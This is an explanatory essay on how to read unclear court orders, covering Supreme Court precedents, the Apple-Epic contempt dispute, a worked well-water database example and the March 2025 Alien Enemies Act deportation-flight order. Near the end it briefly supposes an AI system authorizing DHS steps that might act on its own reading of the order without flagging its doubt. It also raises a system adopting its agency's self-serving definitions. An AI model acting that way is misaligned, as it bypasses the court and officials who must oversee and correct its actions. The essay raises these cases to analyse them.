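The tests can also lead to different readings. A textual approach gives priority to the ordinary meaning of the words, as a reasonable person would understand them in context. A purposive approach gives priority to the reading that best serves the court's reasons for making the order. The Supreme Court has used both, and which one fits depends partly on how the order came about.

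### Orders that the parties negotiated

A consent decree is a court order whose terms the two sides have agreed on. The leading case on reading one is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armour & Co* (1971). In 1920 the government accused the country's five largest meatpackers of trying to monopolize food, and the companies accepted a decree the same day. It barred them from dealing in a long list of groceries and from owning any interest in a business that did. Half a century later the bus company Greyhound, which also ran restaurants and canteens, bought most of the stock in Armour, one of the five meatpackers. The government argued that the purchase violated the decree because the decree was meant to keep meatpacking and food retailing apart.

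The government lost by four votes to three. The decree stopped Armour from "engaging in" the grocery trade or "owning" part of it, but nothing in it stopped a food retailer from owning Armour. The drafters could have extended its reach, as they did in a paragraph that covered the companies' "successors and assigns", but they left those words out of the paragraph about shareholders. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a consent decree "cannot be said to have a purpose", because it is a compromise between parties whose purposes conflict. A court must therefore find the decree's scope "within its four corners". Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought the decree was aimed at combinations of meatpackers and food companies, regardless of which bought the other.

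Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court loosened this rule, though it said it had not. In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co.* (1975), a bread company had agreed to stop "acquiring" other bakeries and then acquired some anyway. If "acquiring" meant only the purchase, the company owed one penalty of at most $5,000 per deal. If it also meant keeping the bakery, a judge could impose a penalty for every day the company kept it, and the government wanted $1,000 a day.

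The justices decided, by five votes to four, that "acquiring" included keeping. They allowed a reader to consult the circumstances in which the parties made the agreement, any technical meaning the words had for them, and any document the order expressly incorporated. The agreement had an appendix about the "continuous growth" of big baking companies through acquisition, which would make little sense if the buyer sold each bakery immediately. Antitrust lawyers had also long used "acquire" to cover holding a company as well as buying it. The dissenters thought *Armour* required the opposite result.

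The decisions are more consistent than the dissenters allowed. As the majority pointed out, the Court in *Armour* refused to consider purpose only after finding that the words could not support the government's reading. In the bakery case, "acquiring" could support either reading, so the Court could use context to decide between them. The stakes were also lower, because the company had violated the order on either reading and only the size of the penalty was in doubt.

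Marshall's main justification for the four-corners rule doesn't apply when an agency cites the rule against an injunction that a judge imposed after hearing both sides. A judge who imposes an injunction has a purpose, and Rule 65(d) requires the judge to give reasons.

### Orders that a judge imposed

Under older cases, a reader of an imposed order may consider what the two sides were fighting about. In 1886 the city of Vicksburg, Mississippi, granted a thirty-year franchise to supply its water. When the city later tried to set up a competing system, a court ordered it to "refrain from constructing water works of its own" until the franchise expired. In 1912 the city planned to build a plant but not run it until the franchise had expired. The order's literal wording forbade building the plant before then.

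In *Vicksburg v. Henson* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court let the city build a plant that would open after the water company's franchise ended. The company had sued to prevent competition during the franchise, and nobody had argued about a later plant. The Court held that the extent of a decree depends on the issues in the case and "what the decree was really designed to accomplish". The Court had earlier called it "elementary" that a reader of an uncertain decree may turn to the issuing court's opinion and to the pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case. An order's purpose can narrow it as well as expand it, and in *Henson* the narrower reading benefited the city, which the order bound.

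Context counts for less when the words are clear. The asbestos maker Johns-Manville went bankrupt in 1982, and its insurers agreed to pay $770 million toward compensating victims. In return, a bankruptcy judge barred claims against the insurers "based upon, arising out of or relating to" their Manville policies. More than a decade later, people sued one insurer, Travelers, over its own conduct, alleging among other things that it had conspired to hide the dangers of asbestos. There was evidence that some parties, including Travelers, had originally expected the order to cover only claims about Manville's wrongdoing.

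In *Travelers Indemnity Co. v. Bailey* (2009), seven justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that this evidence made no difference because the injunction's wording unambiguously covered the new lawsuits. Justice Stevens, dissenting, preferred a reading that kept the injunction within a bankruptcy court's powers. He also found it odd that Travelers had agreed to pay $445 million for an order "clarifying" an injunction that was supposedly clear already.

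*Travelers* is hard to reconcile completely with *Henson*, since the waterworks order in *Henson* looked just as plain and the Court still read it narrowly. The best distinction is probably the kind of evidence involved. The justices relied in *Henson* on what the water company had asked the court to decide, but in *Travelers* they disregarded what some parties had expected the order to mean. To respect both decisions, a reader should give real weight to the complaint and the opinion, and very little to either side's account of what it expected.

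A term can also be clear to one audience and unclear to another. In *United States v. Young* (D.C. Cir. 1997), a judge had barred the District of Columbia's corrections department and all its employees from "any retaliatory action" against witnesses in a sexual harassment lawsuit. Sylvia Young, a corrections officer, threatened to slap a colleague who had testified, and later dropped live ammunition on the floor in front of her. Young was convicted of criminal contempt and argued on appeal that the judge had never defined "retaliatory action".

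The appeals court upheld the conviction under an objective test, which considers the order's language, the circumstances in which the judge issued it, and the audience it addressed. Young had signed a form acknowledging that the order bound her, the department had sent a memo to all employees, and two colleagues had warned her to stop. Anyone with common sense would have known that her conduct was "retaliatory action", even if the term's outer limits were unclear. The test depends on what an agency's staff and lawyers should have understood, so an agency can't make a plain term unclear by showing that its software misunderstood it.

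A judge's remarks at a hearing are part of those circumstances, but courts disagree about how much the remarks can affect the written order. In *In re Trump* (2026), for example, D.C. Circuit judges split over whether an order against "removing" people covered handing them to a foreign government. The judge who issued it had said more at the hearing than in the written order.

When the issuing judge later explains an order, appeals courts often defer to the explanation. Notice & Comment, a blog run by the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes one court's reason: the court that wrote an order has "special insight into its meaning". In *Travelers*, the same judge issued the injunction in 1986 and interpreted it in 2004. The justices noted that numerous appeals courts give such readings substantial deference, but didn't decide whether that was correct, because they thought the wording was clear.

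Hessick and Morley want appeals courts to decide the meaning for themselves, as some already do. They accept that the trial judge knows the case best, but think this also makes abuse most likely, since the judge could enforce intentions that never made it into the order. Either way, this deference goes to the judge. None of these decisions gives similar deference to the party that the order binds, so they don't support an AI system treating its own agency's definition of a term as final.

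### Text against purpose

The Supreme Court is now considering how much a court may rely on an order's purpose when it punishes someone for violating the order. In a lawsuit by Epic Games, a judge barred Apple from "prohibiting" app developers from including links to other ways of paying. Apple lifted its ban but began charging a commission of 12 to 27 percent on purchases made through the links. The injunction did not mention commissions, but the judge held Apple in contempt for violating its "spirit".

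The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, is the only federal appeals court that allows contempt on that basis, according to *The Apple-Epic Feud Goes to the Supreme Court* (Lyons, 2026). At the end of June 2026, the justices agreed to hear Apple's appeal, limited to a legal question (*Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*, iClarified, 2026). The case was still pending in late November, when *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) described a coalition of states and companies urging the Court to uphold the contempt ruling.

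Reading an order by its text is mostly fairer to the party it binds. Apple argues that a court shouldn't punish it for violating an injunction's "spirit", according to Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*. Lyons agrees, and points out that the Ninth Circuit later allowed Apple to charge some commission, provided the rate doesn't effectively deter purchases through the links. The appeals court left the trial judge to work out that rate, so Apple would have had to guess it in advance. Lyons also says that after a consent decree broke up the Bell telephone monopoly, the judge in charge read the decree according to its purpose. The regional phone companies routinely asked permission before entering a new business, which slowed them down.

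The federal government has also argued against the "spirit" standard, in a brief by the Solicitor General, who represents it in the Supreme Court. AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026) reports that the brief did not formally take a side in the case. The government has its own interest in the standard because it is often subject to injunctions.

One reason to read an unclear term according to the order's purpose is to protect the party that won the order. In an English case from 1795 that Hessick and Morley describe, a court had barred a man from suing his opponent to collect a debt, so he sued the sheriff who was holding the opponent's money. The judges held the man in contempt, although the injunction did not mention the sheriff.

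The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), which Hessick and Morley also discuss. A court had ordered employers to pay overtime. The employers replaced raises with bonuses to keep the base rate for overtime low, and relabelled some workers as executives, who were exempt. The trial judge refused to hold them in contempt because they had not violated any specific provision. The justices reversed, warning that such a rule would encourage "experimentation with disobedience of the law". They said the employers had taken "a calculated risk" when they could have asked the court what the order meant. Epic makes much the same argument against Apple. According to Law360's *'No Fair Ground Of Doubt'*, Epic told the Supreme Court that Apple's standard would lead to "a never-ending game of whack-a-mole".

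Hessick and Morley answer that the judge can modify the injunction each time someone finds a way around it. That works reasonably well when delay causes little harm, but it does little for a small clinic that misses its payroll while the lawyers argue about a new label for the freeze.

Both approaches can be manipulated. Textual reading rewards a defendant who can rename things, as the employers in *McComb* did. Purposive reading lets a judge find a prohibition after the fact. It can also help a defendant, because anyone can describe a purpose broadly or narrowly. An agency could say that the clinic order was meant to stop "unlawful" suspensions, and then exempt every payment hold that its own lawyers consider lawful. Textual readings are somewhat easier to check, since an outsider can compare the agency's reading with the order's wording.

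Hessick and Morley would therefore read most injunctions by their ordinary meaning. They make an exception for a provision that quotes or incorporates a statute or contract, which courts should read as they normally would that statute or contract. They would also let a judge consider purpose when deciding on a penalty, for example to excuse a merely technical violation.

The most defensible approach for someone trying to comply is to let the order's words determine which readings are possible, then use its purpose to choose among them. *ITT Continental* supports starting with the words. If the purpose clearly points to something the words can't support, the reader should raise the problem with the judge. *McComb* warns against treating the mismatch as a loophole.

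### Why doubt should not always favour the reader

Resolving doubt in favour of the accused makes sense when a court is deciding whether to punish. The First Circuit, for example, reversed a civil contempt finding against two defence lawyers who had accepted fees from a client charged with laundering drug money, because the order protecting the client's assets did not "clearly and unambiguously" forbid them to take the fees. By the time a court is considering punishment, the conduct is in the past, the accused can no longer ask what the order meant, and the judge could have written it more clearly.

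Someone who uses the same rule to decide what to do tomorrow is more likely to go wrong with each additional unclear term. Suppose an order has four unclear terms, each with a 70 percent chance that the judge meant the more demanding reading. If the doubts are independent, an agency that resolves all four in its own favour has about a 0.8 percent chance of being right about the whole order (0.3 to the fourth power), while an agency that takes the likelier reading each time has about a 24 percent chance.

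Doubts in a real order are usually connected, so the gap would often be smaller. But even the better method probably gives at least one wrong reading in this example, which is a good reason to ask the judge when an order has several unclear terms.

Always taking the most demanding reading would also be a mistake. It would have stopped Vicksburg from preparing its own water supply, and it can harm people who were not parties to the case.

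### A worked example: the merged database

Suppose a federal environmental agency runs a public website called the Well Water Database, which holds test results for private wells. In February the agency takes the site offline, and twelve counties sue. On June 3 a judge issues this order:

> Defendants shall restore access to the Well Water Database within seven days.

But in May, the agency's technicians merged the records into a much larger internal system that also contains confidential inspection files, and deleted the old site. Neither the judge nor the agency's lawyer knew about this. An AI system that manages the agency's data now has to carry out the order.

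The operative words are "restore access to the Well Water Database". The deadline is clear. A competent reader could list these readings:

- **Do nothing**, because the database no longer exists.
- **Rebuild the old site** exactly as it was.
- **Publish the well records** from the merged system, with the old search and download tools.
- **Open the whole merged system** to the public.
- **Give accounts to the twelve counties** and nobody else.

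The first reading is weak, but it belongs on the list because somebody at the agency may believe it. If an operator had defined "Well Water Database" in the system's instructions as the retired website, the system might have adopted that reading without considering others.

**Ordinary meaning.** Restoring access means giving people back the access they had. Doing nothing would not do that, and opening the whole system would go too far, because the public never had access to the inspection files. But "database" can mean a set of records or the software that holds them, so the words alone don't show whether the agency must rebuild the old site.

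**Relief requested.** The counties' complaint asked the judge to make "the records" searchable and downloadable again for "the counties and the public". That wording suggests that the records matter more than the software, and it counts against giving accounts only to the counties.

**Reasons.** The judge's opinion explains that the counties used to download the full set of results every month to find contaminated wells. This is good evidence that "access" in the order includes bulk downloads, although the opinion doesn't add a command to the order. The merged system has no bulk download tool, so the agency will have to add one.

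**Hearing record.** The agency's lawyer told the judge that restoring access only required switching the site back on. That was wrong, but it probably explains the short deadline. It also suggests that the judge expected the full service to return, not a reduced version.

**Harm.** The judge wanted to prevent families from drinking contaminated water without knowing it. If county staff had to look up one address at a time, they would miss many of those families. Publishing the same records from the merged system would protect people at least as well as rebuilding the old site, which would take longer than seven days.

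So the best reading is that the order requires publishing the well records. The strongest alternative is that only the twelve counties must get accounts with bulk downloads. After *CASA*, the judge may have meant to protect only the plaintiffs, and the counties could still warn their own residents. But the order contains no such limit, the access that existed before February was public, and the complaint asked for public access.

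The agency's record of its decision could be short:

> Under the chosen reading, the agency must publish all the well records from the merged system by June 10, with search and bulk download, to everyone who could use the old site, and keep the inspection files closed. The main reasons are that "restore" refers to the earlier public service, the complaint asked for the records, and the opinion relies on bulk downloads. The strongest alternative, based on *CASA*, was to provide accounts for the twelve counties only. It was rejected because neither the order nor the complaint limits access in that way. The judge did not know that the agency had merged the database in May and deleted the old site, or that its lawyer's statement at the hearing was wrong. That statement needs correcting.

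## The March 2025 deportation order, read two ways

On the evening of March 15, 2025, two planes were carrying detained Venezuelans towards a prison in El Salvador while federal officials tried to work out what a judge meant by "removing". They had a few hours, whereas the agency in the well-water example had a week to work out what "restore access" meant. The officials concluded that the order let them hand the men over, and did so that night. Judges have disagreed ever since about whether they were right. The lawsuit, *J.G.G. v. Trump*, is named after one detainee's initials.

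### One Saturday, hour by hour

On March 14, President Trump signed a proclamation under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law that lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". The proclamation covered Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. Five detained men sued in Washington that night on behalf of everyone in their position, and the case went to James Boasberg, the chief judge of the federal trial court there.

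The times below are Eastern. They come from the April 2026 opinions of three D.C. Circuit judges and from law professor Marty Lederman's June 2026 Just Security article, *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | The five men file their lawsuit. |
| 9:40 a.m. | Boasberg orders the government not to remove the five "from the United States" for 14 days. Officials keep them in Texas. |
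| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation. |
| 5:00 p.m. | A video hearing opens on whether to protect everyone the proclamation covers. Drew Ensign, a Justice Department lawyer, tells Boasberg he doesn't know whether the government plans any removals in the next 24 or 48 hours. |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns so that Ensign can find out. |
| 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave Texas. |
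| About 6:00 p.m. | The hearing resumes. Ensign has no details to share. The men's lawyers report that two flights have left. |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg extends protection to the whole class and gives directions aloud. |
| 7:25 p.m. | Boasberg enters a written minute order. Both planes are outside US airspace. |
| After midnight | The planes reach El Salvador after a stop in Honduras, and US officials hand the men over. |

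The government removed 137 men under the proclamation, according to Law & Crime. They spent four months in a Salvadoran mega-prison, where their lawyers say guards regularly beat them. Salvadoran officials refused to accept the women and one Nicaraguan man on the planes, so US officials flew them back.

The planes left about an hour before Boasberg gave his directions, so the argument is about what officials could do with people who were already outside the country. Associated Press' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe* (2026) mistakenly puts the departures after the restraining order. If that were right, the flights would have violated the order on any reading.

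### What the judge said and what he wrote

At about 6:45 p.m., Boasberg announced a temporary restraining order "to prevent the removal of the class". He told Ensign to inform government officials immediately that any plane carrying class members had to return to the United States, whether it was already "in the air" or had yet to leave. He let the government choose the method, either "turning around a plane or not embarking anyone on the plane". Lederman and one of the appeals judges take "embarking" to mean "disembarking", because the people in question were already on board.

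Boasberg also said he had no jurisdiction to require the return of passengers who had already landed and gotten off their plane. That remark meant his order covered passengers until they got off, even if they had already left the US. He promised to put the order in writing, "so you don't have to race to write it down".

The written order of 7:25 p.m. opened with "As discussed in today's hearing". It defined the class as "All noncitizens in U.S. custody" who were subject to the proclamation. The government was "ENJOINED from removing members of such class (not otherwise subject to removal)" under the proclamation for 14 days or until the court ordered otherwise. The order did not mention planes, returning anyone or handing anyone over to another government.

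"Removing" therefore has two candidate meanings:

| | Leaving US territory | Leaving US custody |
|---|---|---|
| What "removing" means | Taking someone out of the country | Taking someone out of the country and giving up control of them |
| When officials finished removing the men on the planes | When the planes left US airspace, before 7:25 p.m. | When officials handed the men over, after midnight |
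| What the written order required for those men | Nothing | Keeping them in US custody |
| Main support | Dictionaries, deportation law and the morning order | The 6:45 p.m. directions and the written order's reference to the hearing |

### The case for the territorial reading

The Supreme Court voided Boasberg's order on April 7, 2025. Five of the nine justices held that the men should have challenged their detention by filing habeas corpus petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them. All nine agreed that people facing removal under the Act must get notice and a chance to challenge it in court.

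The dispute about compliance continued, because the order had been binding until then. On April 16, Boasberg found probable cause to believe that officials had committed criminal contempt. He offered not to seek a prosecution if the government took custody of the men again so that they could challenge their removal.

In August 2025, an appeals panel threw out that finding by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Gregory Katsas thought the order was too unclear to support a conviction and would have ended the inquiry. The morning order had used "remove" to mean taking people out of the United States, and he saw no reason for an official to think the word had changed meaning by evening. Neomi Rao objected that Boasberg's offer used the threat of prosecution to make the government comply with an order that no longer existed. She left him to decide whether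 to pursue contempt in the ordinary way. In November, in *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the matter, though six of its judges wrote that the inquiry could go on.

Boasberg resumed it and asked who had decided to go ahead with the handover. The government named Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security. When Boasberg ordered two lawyers to testify, the government returned to the appeals court. On April 14, 2026, a new D.C. Circuit panel told Boasberg to stop, again by two votes to one. Rao wrote the main opinion and this time adopted much of Katsas's analysis of the wording:

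- Dictionaries define "remove" as moving a person or thing from one place to another, which has nothing to do with custody.
- The Alien Enemies Act and ordinary immigration law both use "removal" for expulsion from US territory. The written order itself referred to people "otherwise subject to removal" under those other laws.
- The men's lawyers had asked for a ban on removal and, separately, for the return of anyone already removed but still in US custody. The written order contained only the ban.
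- Boasberg's remarks at the hearing pointed both ways. Of people who had left the country, he had said, "I'm not sure what I can do there."

Rao accepted that the direction to return the planes gave the custody reading "some support". But the judge had promised a written version and the transcript was not available until the next day, so an official would naturally have relied on the written order. In a criminal case, any remaining doubt had to favour the accused.

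The argument about the missing request for return is weaker than it looks, because Boasberg had already granted that request, in substance, at 6:45 p.m. Its omission from the written order shows a refusal only if he meant that order to be complete.

Judge Justin Walker wrote separately to defend that assumption. He agreed that the oral order was binding when Boasberg gave it and that it covered the people in the air. But in his view, the government could comply by keeping them on board, and nobody got off between 6:45 and 7:25 p.m. The written order then replaced the oral one, he reasoned, because telling lawyers not to bother writing something down makes sense only if the later document will contain everything they need. The written order no longer covered people who had already left the country, so the handover violated neither order while it was in force. Walker stressed that this conclusion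 depended on the facts of one evening and had no consequences for other cases.

Walker's account is neat and takes the hearing more seriously than Rao's does, but it depends heavily on one informal remark. Boasberg used the verb "memorializing" for what the minute order would do, and that word normally means recording something. A record that leaves out the most urgent part of a ruling is more likely to be incomplete than to be a new ruling.

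Rao also had a reason that didn't depend on the word "removing". Boasberg already had the name of the responsible official, so she thought he could refer the matter to a prosecutor or drop it. In her view, further hearings would expose confidential national security discussions and let the men's lawyers question government witnesses.

### The case for the custody reading

Judge Michelle Childs dissented from the April decision. She accepted Rao's account of the ordinary meaning of "removal" but denied that it settled the matter. Quoting the Vicksburg waterworks case, she wrote that courts should read an injunction by what it was "really designed to accomplish" and should not parse it like a statute. The purpose was clear because Boasberg had said that flights were leaving and that he had to act immediately. An order that protected only the people still in Texas would have left out the people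 whose departure had made the hearing urgent.

Childs relied on several facts. Boasberg had told Ensign repeatedly that the government was now under restraint, and Ensign had replied that "the government is now under a TRO". Judges in Washington who want a new order to replace an old one normally say so. The opening words of the written order tied it to the hearing. Boasberg had also added "in U.S. custody" to the class definition that the men's lawyers proposed, and everyone on the planes was still in U.S. custody at 7:25 p.m.

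The class definition is helpful but not decisive, because it shows whom the order protected but not what it protected them from. Childs also argued that "removing" describes an action in progress, so the order stopped a removal that was under way. This is her weakest point, because judges nearly always write that a party is "enjoined from" doing something, and that phrase takes an "-ing" verb whether or not the action has begun.

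Childs's other main objection was that the panel had endorsed one party's after-the-fact reading before Boasberg, who wrote the order, could explain it. The August 2025 decision had wiped out his earlier findings, and he was gathering facts again when the panel stopped him. She thought that appeals courts owe a judge's explanation of his own order considerable deference, and that whether an order was clear to its audience is partly a question of fact. She wrote that the majority asked whether the order was "perfectly written" when it should have asked whether officials understood it perfectly. Rao replied that criminal liability can't depend on a judge's "unstated intentions".

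Childs added that the government had to show a "clear and indisputable" right to have the inquiry stopped, and that one reasonable reading against the government was enough to defeat that claim. This argument works against stopping the inquiry early, but it would be awkward at a trial, where two reasonable readings would help the accused.

Lederman, writing in Just Security, focuses on Walker's theory. Walker and Childs agreed that the oral order covered people in the air, and Boasberg had used the word "removal" in that order too, so the word alone can't explain why the written order would cover fewer people. For Walker's theory to hold, Boasberg must have withdrawn the protection within 40 minutes without telling anyone, which would have defeated the purpose of the hearing. Judge Cornelia Pillard, who dissented in August 2025, had called that idea "entirely implausible".

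Lederman also disputes the claim that Boasberg was doing a prosecutor's job. When someone disobeys an order outside the courtroom, the judge issues a notice setting out the essential facts, much as a grand jury issues an indictment. The Justice Department's role begins afterwards, when the judge asks it to present the case at trial. A judge with the power to issue the notice must also be able to find out what happened. Even so, Lederman doubts that a criminal trial is the best response and thinks Boasberg may already have enough evidence to write an opinion about who was responsible.

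The custody reading is the better account of what Boasberg required that evening. The territorial reading fits the operative sentence well, but applying it to the men on the planes requires ignoring the hearing or assuming that Boasberg changed his mind without explanation. It is harder to say whether the order was clear enough to support a conviction. The operative sentence left out the most important instruction, and Boasberg could have avoided the dispute by adding "or transferring them to foreign custody". Someone who had seen only the docket might honestly have chosen the territorial reading.

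### The full court takes the case

The men's lawyers asked all the active judges of the appeals court to reconsider. The ACLU's *Contempt Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argued that the panel's finding of ambiguity would prevent even a referral to a prosecutor and so shield officials from any inquiry. On June 22, 2026, the full court agreed to rehear the case and threw out the panel's ruling (Eakin, 2026, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*). Rao's and Walker's opinions are therefore no longer binding, though lawyers can still cite their reasoning.

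The judges heard three hours of argument on September 29. Brett Shumate, for the Justice Department, called the inquiry "unlawful, unnecessary and futile" and said investigating crimes was a prosecutor's job, the Associated Press reported. Judge Patricia Millett asked whether trial judges may decide if someone has committed contempt in front of them. When Shumate answered that judges lose the authority to investigate, she called the argument "wordplay". Pillard asked whether courts were "at the mercy of the executive". Shumate said the government had complied with the order but acknowledged "disagreement on that".

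Law360's *DC Circ. Weighs Limits On Boasberg's Contempt Inquiry* reports that Shumate also told the judges Boasberg should refer Noem for contempt and move on without bringing anyone else into the inquiry. This was an odd position for a government that denied any violation, but it would have kept the lawyers who advised Noem out of the case.

Most of the judges seemed inclined to let Boasberg continue his contempt probe, according to News From The States' *Appeals court poised to allow contempt probe of DHS deportation flights* (2026). On October 5, IBTimes UK's *Boasberg's Trump Contempt Probe Returns* (2026) described the case as still undecided. A ruling for Boasberg might decide only that the probe may continue, and leave the meaning of "removing" for later.

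### Two sets of legal advice

The government's own lawyers did not agree about the order that night. Several Justice Department lawyers who were working on the case watched the hearing by video. Just Security quotes the emails that one of them sent to the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies:

- **6:48 p.m.**, three minutes after the oral order: the judge had "specifically ordered us" not to remove any class member and to bring back those already in flight.
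- **7:04 p.m.**: anyone in the air should come back, except people with final deportation orders under ordinary immigration law.
- **7:18 p.m.**: please confirm that nobody without such an order "will be taken off these planes when they land". The agencies had to deal with this quickly "to avoid contempt".
- **8:07 a.m. on Sunday**: a reminder that complying with the injunction meant keeping people covered by the proclamation on the planes.

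Officials had already handed the men over by the time of the Sunday email. The sender also asked the agencies to confirm whether conversations were happening "at a higher level within your leadership and ours".

In sworn declarations, Noem said she made the decision after receiving legal advice, and three lawyers described giving it. Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, and Emil Bove, then a senior official in his office, advised her through Joseph Mazzara, the acting general counsel of Homeland Security. Mazzara's advice concerned "the legality of continuing with the transfer of custody". According to Lederman, nobody consulted the lawyers handling the case, one of whom learned of the contrary advice only around midnight.

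The declarations do not reveal what the advice was, because the government treats it as privileged. Lederman infers that Blanche and Bove told Noem the transfer was lawful because the men had left US territory before 7:25 p.m. The inference is strong, because Noem went ahead with the transfer after hearing from Blanche and Bove, and the government gave the court the same explanation that weekend.

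The emails show that a government lawyer who had heard Boasberg took the custody reading at once, and the Sunday message shows that the written order didn't change that lawyer's mind. This counts against Walker's theory that the written order plainly replaced the oral one. But a careful lawyer will recommend the safer course even when an order is unclear, so the emails don't prove that this one was clear.

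The senior lawyers can't easily claim that they relied on the docket alone. In his declaration, as Childs summarizes it, Bove acknowledges that he knew about both Boasberg's statements at the hearing and Boasberg's written orders. Lederman argues that if Blanche and Bove sincerely thought the two conflicted, they should have talked to the lawyers on the case and then asked Boasberg. He believes they avoided asking because they knew the answer. No court has decided whether he is right about their state of mind.

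Much else remains in dispute:

- **Whether the oral order was binding at all.** The Justice Department denies that it was a "binding injunction", according to Larson (2026), in *Boasberg Contempt Hearing for Noem Found on Appeal to Be 'Abuse'*. Walker and Childs both rejected that position.
- **Whether the government planned to defy the courts.** Erez Reuveni, a department lawyer who lost his job after raising concerns, says that Bove told colleagues they might need to consider responding to judges with an obscenity, as NOTUS's *Federal Judge Puts DOJ Back in the Crosshairs* reports. Bove denies Reuveni's claims.
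- **What Ensign knew at 5 p.m.** Lederman writes that Ensign had attended a meeting the day before at which Bove said planes would leave that weekend. Rao found Ensign's statements to the court consistent with the later declarations, whereas Childs thought that the declarations contradicted what the government had said earlier.
- **Who was on a third plane**, which left at about 7:36 p.m. The government swore that everyone aboard was removable under other laws. Childs did not want the appeals court to assume so before anyone had found the facts.

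The government's overall position is that it "did not violate any court order", according to its filing, quoted in Law & Crime's *'The government did not violate any court order'*. A separate appeal concerns a later order requiring the government to help bring the deported men back. Two judges clashed over it in September 2026, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Judges Clash Over Fate Of Deported Venezuelans*.

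### Three rules for the same evening

Suppose the Department of Homeland Security had used an AI system to authorize each step of the operation, including the handover in El Salvador. The system had access to the docket, the planes' locations and a live transcript of the hearing, so Rao's point about the transcript arriving a day late would not apply. Its designers had given it the hard constraint "obey court orders" and one further rule for unclear orders.

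**Follow the written text only.** At 7:25 p.m. this system would have blocked any new flight under the proclamation but authorized the handover of the men already in the air. It would have read "removing" in its ordinary sense and found no instruction about people who had already left. As with other textual readings, outsiders can check the result and the judge can't enlarge the order later.

But the system would also have ignored the oral order for 40 minutes. If a plane had landed at 7:10 p.m., the system would have let everyone off, which even Walker's opinion implies would have been a violation. The written order also begins by referring to the hearing, so the system would need another rule for whether to follow that reference. If it followed the reference, it would find the direction to return the planes.

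**A system following the reading that best protects the court's power to decide** would have told the crews at 7:25 p.m. to keep every class member on board and bring them back. It would not have needed to guess what might put the men beyond the court's reach, because Boasberg had said he could not order anyone's return after they had landed and left the plane. The return of the women and the Nicaraguan man suggests the instruction could have been carried out.

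As a general rule, though, it heavily favors judges. A system that always protects a court's power will do so even when the court has no power over the case, and the Supreme Court decided three weeks later that this case belonged in Texas. The system would also turn the planes around based on its own interpretation, without telling anyone that it was unsure what the order meant. If that interpretation turned out to be wrong, the government would have lost the flights and disrupted an arrangement with another country for nothing.

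**Hold and ask.** At 7:25 p.m. this system would have refused to authorize the handover and asked Boasberg, through the government's lawyers, whether the written order forbade giving El Salvador custody of class members who had already left US airspace. A plane can't stop in midair, so the designers would have to decide in advance what "hold" means. Here it could mean continuing to Honduras, where the planes were due to stop anyway, and keeping everyone aboard under US control there.

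Boasberg would probably have answered in time. The department's lawyers had been emailing his chambers all day, and he later wrote that they would have received a rapid reply. More than four hours remained before the planes reached El Salvador. If he had said the order didn't cover the men, the handover could have gone ahead a little late.

The rule works only if the system notices the doubt and asks the right person about it. The written sentence looks clear until one compares it with the hearing. The lawyer who sent the emails would have told the system to keep the men on the planes. Blanche and Bove would presumably have told it what they told Noem, and it would have authorized the handover.

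## Asking the issuing court to clarify

The lawyers who advised Noem on the night of March 15 could have asked Boasberg what his order covered. Lawyers usually do this by filing a motion to clarify, a request that the court state what its existing order means without changing it.

A motion to clarify rests on a court's power to interpret and enforce its own orders, which the Supreme Court treated as obvious in the *Travelers* asbestos case. No federal rule of procedure provides for such a motion. In *Regal Knitwear*, the 1945 decision about "successors and assigns", the justices said that companies unsure whether an order covered a planned transaction should ask the court that issued it. A judge may decline to answer, but the justices thought judges would rarely leave people "in the dark as to their duty toward the court" when the question came from a concrete situation.

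### How a motion to clarify works

Either side can file a motion to clarify, as the plaintiffs did in the birthright citizenship litigation. Someone outside the case who is bound by the order can usually ask too, though the judge may want that person to join the case first. A federal agency normally has to go through the Justice Department.

A useful motion quotes the words at issue, sets out the competing readings, describes what the party plans to do and gives the date by which it needs an answer. Many courts also require the party to consult the other side first, which sometimes settles the matter. In the clinic example, the core of the motion could read:

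> Friday's order says the agency "shall not suspend payments to grantees of the Rural Clinic Program". "Grantees" could mean the thirty clinics that sued or all 400 in the program. "Suspend" could mean only the freeze, or it could also include holding a single invoice that looks like a duplicate. The agency has paid the thirty clinics, except for eleven invoices worth $64,000 that match invoices it paid in March. It plans to keep holding those eleven and to leave the other 370 clinics unpaid. Does the order forbid either? The next payment run closes at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, and two of the 370 clinics have told the agency they will miss payroll without it.

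Because the agency describes its plan, the judge can answer yes or no. The judge needs the last sentence to decide how fast to respond, even though it doesn't help the agency.

Vague questions get much less. In August 2025 the government put three questions to Amir Ali, the judge in the foreign-aid case, who had barred agencies from giving effect to cancellations of aid awards issued between January 20 and February 13. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. United States Department of State* (2025) contains Ali's answers, which took 59 days:

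- **Did agencies have to restore an award that they had cancelled before February 13 and then cancelled again after reviewing it individually?** Ali said no. The agencies could rely on the later cancellation, but they could not use the later review to justify the earlier one.
- **Could agencies carry out an early cancellation if the recipient had "manifested consent"?** Ali wrote that the government had not explained what it meant by that. He said only that an agency and a recipient were free to agree on an early end date.
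- **Did the injunction cover awards that agencies had cancelled for reasons unrelated to the president's executive order on foreign aid?** The government mentioned "at least a handful" of these but did not explain what it needed to know. Ali repeated the words of the injunction.

Someone who thinks an order is wrong, rather than unclear, needs a different motion:

| Motion | What it asks the judge to do | Time limit |
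|---|---|---|
| Clarify | Explain what the order already requires | None |
| Modify or dissolve | Change or end the order, usually because the facts or the law have changed significantly | None |
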